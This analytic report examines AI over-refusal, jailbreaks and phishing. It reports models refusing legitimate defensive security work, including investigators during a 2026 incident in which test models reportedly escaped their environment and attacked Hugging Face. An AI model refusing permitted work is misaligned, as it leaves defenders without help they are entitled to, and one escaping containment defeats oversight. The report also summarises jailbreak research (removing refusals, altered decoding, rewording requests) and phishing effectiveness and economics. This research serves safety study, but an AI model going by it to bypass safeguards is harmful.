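The harm from over-refusal is clearest in security work. Defenders have to analyse malicious software and trace how intruders got in, and their questions often use the same words as an attacker's. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) points out that a task can read like an attack even when it is authorised and takes place in a deliberately vulnerable test system.

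Campbell and colleagues studied 2,390 requests that students made while defending live systems in the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. All the requests were legitimate, yet the models refused 12.2 per cent of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent, GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6 per cent. These models date from 2024, so current ones may refuse at different rates.

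The models refused 30.5 per cent of requests that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2 per cent of those that didn't, but the terms alone don't explain the pattern. A classifier that used a numerical representation of each request's meaning predicted refusals fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83, while one that used only the presence of attack terms or a claim of permission scored 0.57, little better than guessing. The models seem to refuse requests that resemble harmful ones in meaning, as many requests for defensive work do.

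The models refused more often when told that the work was authorised. They refused 21.8 per cent of requests that mentioned the contest or the defending team, compared with 11.6 per cent of the others. When Campbell and colleagues removed these claims and kept the tasks the same, the rate fell to 13.7 per cent. They suggest that the models may have learned to treat such claims as a trick, because people who write jailbreaks often pretend to be security researchers.

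The refusal rates are probably too high, because the researchers used a program that detected refusals by matching phrases. If it overcounted everywhere by as much as it did in the check against human readers, the overall rate would be about 8.5 per cent instead of 12.2. The differences between tasks are even less reliable. Malware analysis had a refusal rate of 34.3 per cent and log analysis had none, but helpful answers about malware are also the most likely to contain warnings that the program wrongly counts as refusals. The experiment with claims of authorisation is better evidence, because it compares the same tasks with and without the claim.

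Models seldom refuse ordinary programming tasks on safety grounds. *SkillShield* (2026) tested six models on 731 harmless software tasks and found no such refusals under any of five existing defences. Its own method adds written security rules to the model's instructions. Rules that named specific dangerous commands caused almost no refusals, but one set derived from past failures made a model refuse 16.3 per cent of the harmless tasks. Those rules relied on broader warning signs that also appeared in some harmless tasks.

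Over-refusal can hinder the response to an emergency. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Leading closed models then refused to help reconstruct the attack, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among them and reports that their safeguards misidentified the investigators' reverse engineering as an attempted exploit. Kumari, in *Decoded*, likewise explains that the models couldn't distinguish a security team investigating a real attack from someone planning one.

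The investigators switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on their own machines to help them work through more than 17,000 log events, establish the timeline and find out which credentials the attackers had touched. LeMagIT's *HugginFace montre comment les garde-fous des LLM nuisent à leur utilité*, a French account of the incident, adds that running the model locally kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. It also reports Hugging Face's complaint that no usage policy had restrained the attacker, while hosted models' safeguards had delayed the defence.

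This is strong evidence that over-refusal can hinder defenders at a bad moment, but weaker evidence for altered decoding. The investigators solved their problem by switching models, and none of these accounts describes them changing how a model picked its words. The "guardrails" mentioned in the reports could be built-in refusals, external classifiers or both. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open-weight models, although that doesn't make its account of the blocked requests wrong.

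### The case for refusing anyway

The main defence of these refusals is that a safeguard has only the text of a request as evidence. If an attacker and a defender send the same question, it must answer both or refuse both, so some errors are unavoidable. Phishing is a disputed case, because a criminal and a company training its staff may ask for the same fake email.

Which error to prefer depends on the stakes. Let p be the share of people sending a given request who mean harm, H the harm from answering one of them, and B the benefit of answering one legitimate user. Refusing is better on average when:

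p > B / (B + H)

If the harm is 99 times as large as the benefit, refusing is better when more than 1 per cent of senders mean harm. A developer could then be right to turn away dozens of honest users for each attacker it stops. If harm and benefit are about equal, answering is better unless most senders are malicious.

Applying the rule is difficult because nobody knows p, and people disagree about H. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) concluded that measuring how robust models' refusals are in security work wasn't yet realistic, partly because there is no consensus about what models should refuse. It also found that refusals depended almost entirely on the user's request rather than the setting in which the model was acting. Some of the uncertainty about intent therefore exists because models don't use evidence available to them.

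A user's claim to have permission is weak evidence, because anyone can type one. A company that hosts a model can instead check who its customers are and give verified security teams wider access. A downloaded model has no comparable way to check its user, so its built-in refusals have to apply to everyone alike.

The rule also assumes that a refusal stops the attacker. On a downloaded model, a determined attacker can often get around the refusal by altering the decoding or in other ways, while a defender who keeps the default settings still gets no help. Campbell and colleagues make a similar point about attackers who use models without safety training. H should therefore count only the harm that the refusal prevents, which makes refusing borderline security questions harder to justify in an open-weight model than in a hosted one.

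That doesn't settle whether open-weight models help defenders more than attackers overall. After the break-in, more than 70 companies signed a letter urging American policymakers not to prohibit such models, arguing in part that defenders need them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. But Help Net Security reports that he rejected the claim that open access necessarily favours defence, arguing that it is at least as likely to favour attackers where they have a strong natural advantage. He wants models tested rigorously before release to find out whether a particular one raises the risk.

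## How useful answers are once the refusal is gone

A model that stops refusing may still give a poor answer. Souly and colleagues suggested in 2024 that jailbreaks generally make models less capable. Later researchers measured the loss on questions with known answers and found that it ranges from almost none to nearly all of a model's accuracy.

### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, define this loss as a share of the model's original accuracy:

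tax = (B − J) / B

The jailbreak tax is (B − J) / B, where B is the accuracy of the original model, which answers the questions freely, and J is the accuracy under a jailbreak, counting only the questions that the model doesn't refuse. If accuracy falls from 60 to 40 per cent, the tax is (60 − 40) / 60, or one third. The same fall is 20 percentage points, so it matters which figure a study reports.

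J counts only the questions the model answers, so it measures the quality of the answers separately from the jailbreak's success rate. Suppose a jailbroken model answers 500 of 1,000 questions and gets 200 right. J is 40 per cent, but a user who asks one of the 1,000 questions has a 20 per cent chance of a correct answer.

### Making harmless questions forbidden

It is hard to measure how much bypassing a refusal lowers the quality of answers to harmful requests. Checking a set of weapon instructions takes expertise, and researchers rarely have a version of the model without refusals for comparison. Nikolić and colleagues avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions in biology and mathematics.

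The researchers made models refuse questions in three ways. Some models received a standing instruction not to answer questions on the topic. Others had extra training on questions paired with refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights are private, the researchers had another model rewrite school mathematics problems to mention bombs or drug trafficking, which triggered Claude's existing refusals. To check whether the odd wording itself made the problems harder, they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions.

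"The Jailbreak Tax" tested eight jailbreaks on five benchmarks. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9 per cent of the school mathematics problems. Under the most damaging jailbreak, it lost 91 per cent of that accuracy and solved only about 8 per cent of the problems. The largest loss in the study was 92 per cent, but some jailbreaks reduced accuracy by almost nothing. How often a jailbreak succeeded was a poor guide to how much accuracy the model lost.

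The heaviest losses in accuracy came from jailbreaks that substantially rewrote the request. The refusal training did not cause the loss, since a Llama model trained to refuse mathematics scored 84.6 per cent on questions in the humanities and social sciences, compared with 83.6 per cent before the training. Losing the refusal did not cause it either, because further training that undid the refusals largely preserved accuracy, as did a simple instruction to answer.

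In one example, a model correctly worked out that one worker would earn 20 kilograms more cargo than another. It refused the same problem when the cargo was drugs. Under a jailbreak, it explained its reasoning in detail but reached the wrong answer, 7 kilograms. StrongREJECT's judge could easily give a detailed but wrong answer like this a high score.

For most jailbreaks, the tax was similarly high in models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Harder problems did not clearly increase it. The most damaging jailbreak removed more than 80 per cent of the accuracy on the hardest competition problems, slightly less than on school mathematics. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26 per cent on the reworded problems, so the tax also appears when a jailbreak gets past a developer's own safety training.

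### Stronger models can lose less

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy much less in more capable models. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models on five multiple-choice benchmarks, most of them in biology. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 per cent of its accuracy (20.4 percentage points), while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7 per cent (7.1 points) when allowed its maximum amount of reasoning.

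For each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score. This makes sense for estimating the worst case, since an attacker could also try several. But the highest of ten scores is usually partly due to luck, so the figures may slightly understate how much usefulness the answers lose.

Jailbreaks reduced performance more on tasks that require reasoning than on tasks that require recall. Zhu and colleagues measured how much each benchmark depends on reasoning by comparing the models' accuracy, without a jailbreak, when they did and did not reason before answering. Reasoning added only 1 percentage point on a set of biology questions but 25 points on GPQA Diamond, which contains difficult science questions. The average loss under jailbreaks was 12.0 per cent on the biology questions and 21.8 per cent on GPQA Diamond. An early mistake can spoil every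 later step, so the pattern is plausible, but five benchmarks are too few to establish it.

Performance may drop even more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test on a multi-step biology task, a subset of the jailbreaks lowered the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40 per cent. Nikolić and colleagues cite earlier work that found little loss on tasks of this kind, but it tested only one jailbreak. The size of the loss on longer tasks is still unclear.

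An average loss also gives little protection against someone who can choose the method, because the least damaging jailbreaks lower the strongest model's performance by only around 2 per cent or less. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks degrading performance when they argue that a model is safe. That seems right, even though their tests cover a single company's models and use harmless questions in place of harmful ones. Most of the 28 jailbreaks fail against Anthropic's current external classifiers, so the average includes many methods that would not work on its hosted service.

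### Why both studies can be right

The two headline figures measure different things, since 92 per cent is the largest loss in one study and 7.7 per cent is the average loss for the strongest model in the other. Both studies also found jailbreaks that caused very little loss.

The two studies disagree more directly about whether capability helps, probably in part because they used different jailbreaks. The most damaging ones in Nikolić and colleagues' study relied on another model to rewrite the request. If the rewrite drops or changes a detail, even a very capable model will solve the wrong problem. Zhu and colleagues altered each question by a fixed procedure, and much of the loss in weaker models came from misunderstanding the altered questions, which stronger models understand better.

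The two studies also tested different models. Nikolić and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 3.1, all from the same generation, while Zhu and colleagues compared several generations of Claude and let the strongest model reason at length. Increasing a model's size within a generation may not add the abilities that helped the newer Claude models.

The type of question also limits how large the tax can be. A model that guesses among four options is right 25 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 70B normally scored 79.2 per cent on the biology questions, so if a jailbreak reduced it to guessing, the tax would be only 68 per cent. Mathematics problems without answer options don't have this limit. Zhu and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions, which may have kept the losses in their study lower, but they also counted unanswered questions as wrong, which would make the losses larger.

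### What altered decoding does to the answer

Neither study tested altered decoding. Nikolić and colleagues changed the prompt or the weights, and Zhu and colleagues changed the prompt while keeping the temperature fixed. In the second study, the loss grew with the amount of text a jailbreak added (a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match in order). Altered decoding need not add text, so the model receives the original question and this source of loss disappears.

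Both studies include jailbreaks with a low jailbreak tax, which suggests that a model can stop refusing without losing skill. If altered decoding leaves the text coherent, the answer should be about as good as the model's answers to similar harmless questions. This applies to drawing more samples at an ordinary temperature, because each answer comes from the model's usual probabilities. However, some answers that get past a refusal will still be hedged or incomplete. *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration* (2026), a preprint about a decoding-time method, claims a lower jailbreak tax than existing methods on tests that include mathematics.

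A high temperature is more likely to spoil the answer. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen open-weight models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters on harmless questions from a set of school mathematics problems and from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with ten options each. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3 without truncation, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, and the other seven lost at most 10.

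The table shows one model from each group, with the loss calculated in the same way as the jailbreak tax.

| Model and task | Accuracy at 0.7 (%) | Accuracy at 1.3 (%) | Relative loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, school mathematics | 74.0 | 42.7 | 42 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU-Pro | 38.0 | 5.3 | 86 |
| Qwen3 4B, school mathematics | 95.3 | 96.7 | None |
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU-Pro | 58.0 | 60.0 | None |

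A higher temperature can do about as much damage as the most damaging jailbreaks, but it barely affects some models. Size explains only part of this difference. Hermes 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B share a base model and differ only in their later training, yet Hermes lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro and Llama lost 38.

Most of the lost answers were attempts that hit the length limit or never gave an answer. The share of such attempts rose by 26 to 78 percentage points in the six fragile models, while the share of wrong answers did not rise. The answers that finished at 1.3 were about as accurate as those from greedy decoding in three of these models and less accurate in the other three.

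When a failed answer is gibberish, the loss of accuracy hinders misuse less than the figures suggest, because anyone can see the failure and try again. If one attempt in four produces a finished answer, a user needs four attempts on average. But the wrong answer about the smuggled cargo looked like a proper solution, and only someone able to check it would know to discard it.

Long answers are more likely than short ones to go off course at high temperatures. At a temperature of 0.7, the typical MMLU-Pro answer had 398 tokens, compared with 212 for the school mathematics problems, and the models collapsed at lower temperatures on MMLU-Pro than on the mathematics problems. If each token had a 0.2 per cent chance of sending the text off course, the chance of this happening at least once would be about 35 per cent over 212 tokens and 55 per cent over 398. A high temperature should do more harm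 to a long set of technical instructions than to a short message.

Truncation recovers most of the accuracy lost at high temperature. At a temperature of 1.3, every truncation rule that La Rosa tested improved the fragile models, and the best rule for each model and task brought accuracy to within six points of its level at 0.7. La Rosa picked the best rule after seeing the results, so a user who chose one in advance would probably recover less. The rules made little difference where accuracy had held up without truncation.

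This fits Larsen's suggestion that less coherent answers may explain the low rate of full compliance at a temperature of 1.0. Larsen switched truncation off, while Howard and colleagues kept it on for Qwen2.5-7B and saw little garbled text even at 2.0. But most of those responses were refusals, which are usually short, and a long harmful answer would have more chances to go wrong. Neither study checked whether the answers that replaced refusals were correct.

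La Rosa used only 50 questions per task, and the MMLU-Pro questions in the main test were all about business. The models answered without a long chain of thought, so reasoning models may behave differently. The collapse still seems real, since it also occurred when La Rosa ran the most fragile model with different software.

A low temperature does not always give the most coherent text. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios* (2026) reports that when models answered questions about documents of 128,000 tokens or more, almost every model that produced endless answers did so most often at temperature 0 and least often at 1.0. The effect was negligible at 32,000 tokens, so it should rarely matter for a short request.

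### The safety gap

The jailbreak tax measures how much skill a model loses when it stops refusing. The safety gap measures how much dangerous help becomes available. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define it as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. The researchers work at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation. They estimate that capability by multiplying two numbers:

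effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry or cyber security that the model answers correctly. The questions are harmless but test knowledge related to weapons and attacks. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. A model with 70 per cent accuracy and 5 per cent compliance scores 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. If compliance rises to 95 per cent after the model loses its refusals, the score is 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665, and the safety gap is 0.665 − 0.035 = 0.63.

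To keep refusals from affecting the accuracy score, the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D as the first token and took the most probable letter as the model's choice, instead of letting it write an answer. This works even if the most probable token overall would have started a refusal.

Researchers tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, before and after changing the weights to remove the refusals. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5 per cent of the dangerous requests, and the altered ones with up to 95 per cent. Accuracy hardly changed, so the refusals had hidden the models' knowledge without removing it.

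The gap in scores between the original and altered models widened with scale because larger models answered more accurately. In the Llama family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55 per cent at 1 billion parameters to about 85 per cent at 405 billion. If compliance rose from 5 to 95 per cent in both models, the gap would be about 0.50 for the smaller one and 0.77 for the larger. With refusals in place, most of the original models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, so testing only the released versions would not reveal this growth.

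The quality of answers to harmless trivia questions also depended on how the refusals were removed. Further training usually lowered the answers' ratings by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Editing the weights directly had little effect on the ratings.

The score is only a rough estimate of danger because it uses a model's results on harmless questions to estimate how well it would answer dangerous requests. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that this could overstate the risk. Guessing also inflates the score. A model that guessed on every question and answered every dangerous request would get 0.25, because each question has four options. Correcting for guessing would lower all the scores, but small models' scores would fall the most, so the gap would widen even faster with scale.

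Altered decoding would usually open only part of this gap, because it leaves many refusals in place. In Howard and colleagues' test of Qwen2.5-7B at a temperature of 2.0, ten samples produced a coherent non-refusal for 25 per cent of the refused prompts. With the 70 per cent accuracy from the example above, this gives a score of 0.175, compared with 0.665 after a change to the weights. Even 0.175 may be too high, since some of the non-refusals were harmless evasions. However, more samples would raise the score, and older models can be much less resistant to altered decoding, as Qi and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B-Chat showed.

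A small gap can mean that a model rarely refused to begin with, so it doesn't show that the model is safe. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government evaluators found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block requests for help with offensive cyber operations, and they rated it above GLM-5.2 at such tasks. Altered decoding would add little to the cyber risk from Kimi K3, because the model already helps under its default settings.

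The absolute level of capability therefore matters as much as the gap. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to find that level for OpenAI's gpt-oss before its release. They removed its refusals and also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cyber security. It still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, although it may have slightly exceeded other open-weight models in biology. The estimate comes from the company that wanted to release the model. But altered decoding is a much weaker attack that involves no such training, so it should give an attacker less capability than this worst case.

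Such estimates go out of date quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested cyber skills and found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the leading closed models, and it has since measured a smaller lag. Removing refusals from a current open-weight model can therefore expose more skill than removing them from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models that Dombrowski and colleagues tested.

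## Phishing text: what removing refusals adds

Phishing is fraud in which the sender of a message poses as someone the recipient trusts and asks for a click, a password or a payment. Writing such a message takes far less skill than answering the biology and cyber security questions behind the safety gap, and altered decoding has few chances to introduce errors in a short email. Almost any current open-weight model could write one. How much a model's refusals protect people depends on whether it would refuse under normal decoding and on how much of the fraud consists of writing.

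### Why the text gives so little away

Suppose a model writes a polite email inviting university staff to register for an event through a link. A criminal could send it to collect passwords, a security team could send it to train staff, and the events office could send it for a real event. The text can be identical in all three cases, while the sender, the link's destination and what happens to the data entered there differ. The harm comes from sending the message, so nobody can tell from the text alone whether refusing to write it would be correct or an over-refusal.

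Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, argue that a good phishing email differs from a marketing email only in its intention. A model that couldn't write good phishing emails would be of little use for marketing emails. The recipients in their study also disagreed about what looks suspicious. The same gift card offer attracted some and put others off.

An external classifier has the same difficulty. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) tests how well models sort 3,300 real emails and 19,800 synthetic variants into phishing, spam and valid mail. It reports that Qwen2.5 72B and Gemini 3.1 Pro detected phishing well, but that their performance depended on whether they also received metadata, the technical information that comes with an email. They struggled to separate spam from valid mail, a distinction that is partly a matter of opinion. A mail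 filter at the receiving end can examine the sender's address and the link, but a filter that monitors a model's output can examine only the request and the text.

### The first trials

In their 2023 trial, Heiding and colleagues sent emails to 112 people at a university. Emails written by GPT-4 drew clicks from 30 to 44 per cent of recipients, compared with 69 to 79 per cent for emails that people wrote using a set of expert rules, and 19 to 28 per cent for an ordinary phishing email. The lower figure in each range counts everyone, and the higher one leaves out people who never responded to the researchers.

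A year later, the gap between model and expert had closed. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports a test on 101 participants, randomly divided into four groups of about 25. They had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails but hadn't been told that the emails would imitate phishing. The click rate was 12 per cent for a control email adapted from ordinary spam, 54 per cent for an email by human experts, 54 per cent for fully automated emails, and 56 per cent for automated emails that a person could correct. For the automated emails, GPT-4o searched the web for information about each participant and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the text.

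With groups this small, the true click rate for the automated emails could be anywhere from about 35 to 71 per cent. The trial shows convincingly that they beat the control email, but it can't show that they equal the experts'. The comparison is also uneven, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the software tailored each message to its recipient. Automated personalisation therefore did about as well as one carefully designed general email. A journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), reports the same click rates, so its data are older than its date suggests.

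*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger trial, with 9,129 employees at a US public university. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote three emails from the same instructions, and the researchers lightly edited the human versions so the pairs matched in sender, subject and urgency. Every email appeared to come from inside the university, as it would if a criminal had taken over a colleague's account.

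| Apparent sender and subject | Clicks, human author (%) | Clicks, GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's supervisor, professional development | 21.7 | 21.3 |
| University office, a coming solar eclipse | 6.7 | 10.3 |
| Unknown colleague, a job offer | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| All three | 10.9 | 12.2 |

The share of people who went on to enter data was 4.8 per cent for the human emails and 5.4 per cent for GPT-4's. Bethany and colleagues mark the overall difference in clicks as statistically significant, but a standard two-sided test on their figures gives about a 7 per cent probability of a gap this large by chance alone. GPT-4 had a clear advantage only with the eclipse email, and since each author wrote just one email on that subject, the advantage may be specific to that email.

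The apparent sender mattered far more than who wrote the message. People were more than four times as likely to click when the message seemed to come from their supervisor as when it came from a stranger with a job offer. Of the employees who entered data, 34 answered a questionnaire. They agreed most strongly (4.77 on a scale of 1 to 5) that the internal address had influenced their trust, but a language model can't supply such an address.

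### Trials from 2025 and 2026

The models in those trials were all closed and are now old. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran open-weight models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Phi families on their own hardware. They tested spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors each message to one person, on 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular security training.

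| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Clicks (% of delivered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4 |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2 |
| General, written by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7 |
| General, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1 |

Czybik and colleagues give the first rate as 10.0 per cent because they divide by emails sent, whereas their other rates use emails delivered. They conclude that personalisation by models nearly triples the click rate, but this overstates the effect because the groups differed in more than the email they received. Personalised emails could go only to people with information about them online, which most recipients of the general emails lacked. About 600 recipients of the general emails did have a public profile. Their click rates ranged from 3.3 to 7.6 per cent across subgroups and averaged about 6 per cent. On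 this like-for-like comparison, personalisation nearly doubled the click rate.

A senior security researcher wrote the manual emails, spending seven minutes on each recipient and using the same information as the models. The 24.2 per cent result is based on 99 delivered emails, so the true rate could be between about 17 and 34 per cent, but even the bottom of that range is well above the models' rate. The smallish open-weight models in this trial, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters, therefore did not write phishing emails as well as an expert.

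The models' advantage was their lower cost. Each email took about 45 seconds and cost less than 3 cents, or roughly 30 cents per click. The researcher's time would have cost about $17 per click at $34.55 an hour, the average American wage that Heiding and colleagues use in their own cost estimates. An attacker targeting one particular person would still do better to write the email by hand, but one who would settle for any of several thousand employees would choose the models.

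More information about a target did not make the emails more effective. People with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3 per cent of the personalised emails, about half the rate of everyone else. When the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased it and drifted from the subject, so the emails contained fewer concrete details about the recipient. People with a large public presence may also be warier.

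The university warned its staff a week before the trial that an exercise was coming, which probably made the trial understate the danger. But it also let the emails through its spam filter, which had the opposite effect.

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 emails written by several models to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California, and 12 people (11 per cent) clicked on a link. Meta's models wrote 91 of the emails, which drew 8 of the 12 clicks, while 73 emails by DeepSeek and GPT models drew none. These numbers are too small to rank the models, particularly since the volunteers received different kinds of email. The trial shows that machine-written phishing can deceive older people, but not that it deceives more of them than human-written phishing, because it included no human-written emails for comparison.

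Click rates from different trials are hard to compare. According to Czybik and colleagues, Weinz, Zannone and colleagues (2025) tested more than 36,000 people in three organisations for *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats* and saw rates above 30 per cent, particularly in smaller companies. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025) also found that dangerous responses to phishing vary greatly between organisations. The fall from 54 per cent in one trial to 10 per cent in another therefore does not show whether models are getting better or worse at phishing. Comparisons within a trial are more useful, and in those the model's emails usually did about as well as ordinary phishing or better. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) found that personalised machine-written messages aroused less suspicion than real phishing emails.

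### Did the models refuse?

Models mostly did not refuse to write phishing emails unless the request openly called them phishing. In 2023, ChatGPT refused requests that used the word but wrote an equivalent message when it was left out. In the 2024 trial, Heiding and colleagues again found that most models refused a request openly labelled as phishing and accepted an ordinary one. When a model refused, rewording or repeating the request was enough to make it comply. The models never refused to search for information about the targets. Bethany and colleagues got all of their GPT-4 emails with prompts that described ordinary workplace messages.

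Asking again is repeated sampling, but any customer of a hosted chatbot can do it, without open weights or control over decoding.

Heiding and Lermen tested refusals more systematically by sending 40 requests for scam messages aimed at older people to each of six models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The requests fell into four categories of ten, from blunt demands to requests with a false justification. Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. Each of the other four complied with at least 70 per cent of requests in one or more categories. In a separate example, Meta's assistant wrote an email for a user who openly stated an intention to defraud people.

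The open-weight models DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick both complied at an ordinary temperature of 0.7, so someone who downloaded either would have had little reason to alter the decoding. The percentages are rough because each category had only ten requests, and developers may have made their models refuse more since then.

The German trial is less informative about refusals. Czybik and colleagues gave the model that wrote the emails extra training on made-up examples, because small open-weight models often produced badly structured messages. This training changed the model's weights, so the trial doesn't show how the released version would have responded to the same requests.

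These results leave a narrow role for altered decoding. It could help someone who insists on making an openly criminal request to a strict model, but the same person could just as easily describe an ordinary email instead. The remaining refusals mainly affect people who state their purpose, including a security team that asks for a simulated phishing email to train its staff. The students in the cyber-defence contest had the same problem.

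### Marginal risk, stage by stage

The marginal risk of altered decoding is the harm it adds beyond what criminals can already cause with other tools. For phishing, they already have ordinary chatbots, models whose refusals someone else has removed, and old templates, so altered decoding should not be blamed for all the harm from machine-written phishing.

A simple formula for what a campaign brings in shows where text matters:

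income = N × d × c × q × L

Here N is the number of messages sent, d is the share that reach an inbox, c is the share of those that lead to a click, q is the share of clicks that end in a loss, and L is the average loss. Better text can raise c, and cheaper text can raise N, but d, q and L depend mostly on factors other than the text.

Heiding and colleagues used a similar model to estimate profits from the 2024 trial. They assumed that each victim loses $136 and, in their middle case, that 2.35 per cent of clicks produce a victim. With a click rate of 54 per cent for both expert-written and machine-written emails, each email brings in about $1.73. The difference in hourly earnings in this model therefore comes entirely from time. An expert who spends 30 minutes on each email earns about $3.44 an hour, while a person who spends one minute per email supervising the software earns about $100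 an hour after computing costs.

The $100 estimate, however, depends heavily on the share of clicks that lead to a loss. If that share is only 0.6 per cent, the estimate falls to about $23, which is less than the average American wage. Heiding and colleagues had no data on this share for fraud, so they used figures from legitimate online marketing. They also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money. They put the cost of building the software at about $16,000. To recover it, an attacker would have to target between about 2,900 and 54,000 people, depending on the share of clicks that lead to a loss.

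**Choosing targets.** Automation saved the most time on researching targets. When Heiding and colleagues did the work by hand for four people, research took about 23 minutes per person, roughly 70 per cent of the labour, and writing took about 10. The models never refused to do the research, so altered decoding had no refusals to remove. The research is limited by how much public information is available, and Czybik and colleagues found some for only 52 per cent of the university's staff.

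Language models make phishing messages almost free to write, and they remove the spelling mistakes and odd phrasing that once gave many frauds away. Heiding and Lermen point out that models also let criminals write fluently in languages they don't speak. All this adds to the risk, but it comes from language models in general. Removing refusals adds risk only when a model would have refused and the criminal could not have got the same text another way, and the trials suggest that there are few such cases.

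To deliver a phishing email, an attacker still needs a sending address that mail systems will accept. Filters start to reject domains that send too much, so Heiding and colleagues budgeted about one cent per email for new domains. At the university in Bethany and colleagues' trial, automatic systems caught 18,693 phishing attempts in 60 days and missed another 934. Models help a little with delivery by varying the wording of each email, which gets past filters that look for copies of a known message, but they don't supply domains, servers or stolen accounts.

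**Handling replies.** Long frauds, in which a criminal builds up trust over weeks, used to require many hours of typing, much of which a model can now do. *Send to which account?* (2025) describes a defensive system in which a language model answers scammers to waste their time and learn which accounts they use. Its exchanges lasted 12.2 turns over 10.9 days on average, and a criminal's model could presumably keep a victim talking for as long. Refusals might matter more here than in writing a single email, because the purpose becomes clear as the conversation moves towards a request for money. If so, altered decoding could help the criminal. The trials above don't test this, because they stop at the click or the login form.

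To collect the money, the criminal needs an account to receive the payment and a way to move it before a bank or the police can freeze it. Neither text generation nor altered decoding changes this stage much.

Secrecy is one clear advantage that open-weight models offer criminals. Czybik and colleagues assume an attacker who avoids hosted services for this reason. The advantage exists even if the model's refusals are intact, as long as the requests look ordinary, so a policy aimed only at altered decoding would not remove it.

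### What criminals have been seen to use

Criminals' actual use of language models is harder to measure than what the models can do in laboratory trials. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the email security company Barracuda to study hundreds of thousands of malicious and unsolicited emails that its systems had caught between February 2022 and April 2025. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), they assumed that people had written nearly all the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They could therefore calibrate a detector by treating any of those earlier emails it marked as machine-written as a false alarm.

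By April 2025, the study's most precise detector attributed at least 51 per cent of the spam to language models. For business email compromise, in which the sender typically poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment, the figure was at least 14 per cent. Criminals had adopted models much more slowly for the targeted frauds that the trials imitate than for bulk mail, much of which is only unwanted advertising. The lead author, Hao, told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly used AI to correct typing errors and grammar and had not changed their strategies.

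According to teiss' *Hackers using AI to generate phishing emails at scale says Kaseya*, the security company Kaseya found AI-generated content in more than 83 per cent of phishing emails in 2025, a much higher share than the academic estimate. The gap may come partly from real growth and partly from counting any email with some machine-written content. The academic estimate is more credible because it was calibrated against older mail and Kaseya sells protection against phishing, but the estimate is now well over a year old.

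Both figures measure how many malicious emails a model helped to write. They can't show which model was used, whether it refused at first, or whether its help made the emails more effective. The academic sample also contains only emails that Barracuda caught, so it could miss the best ones.

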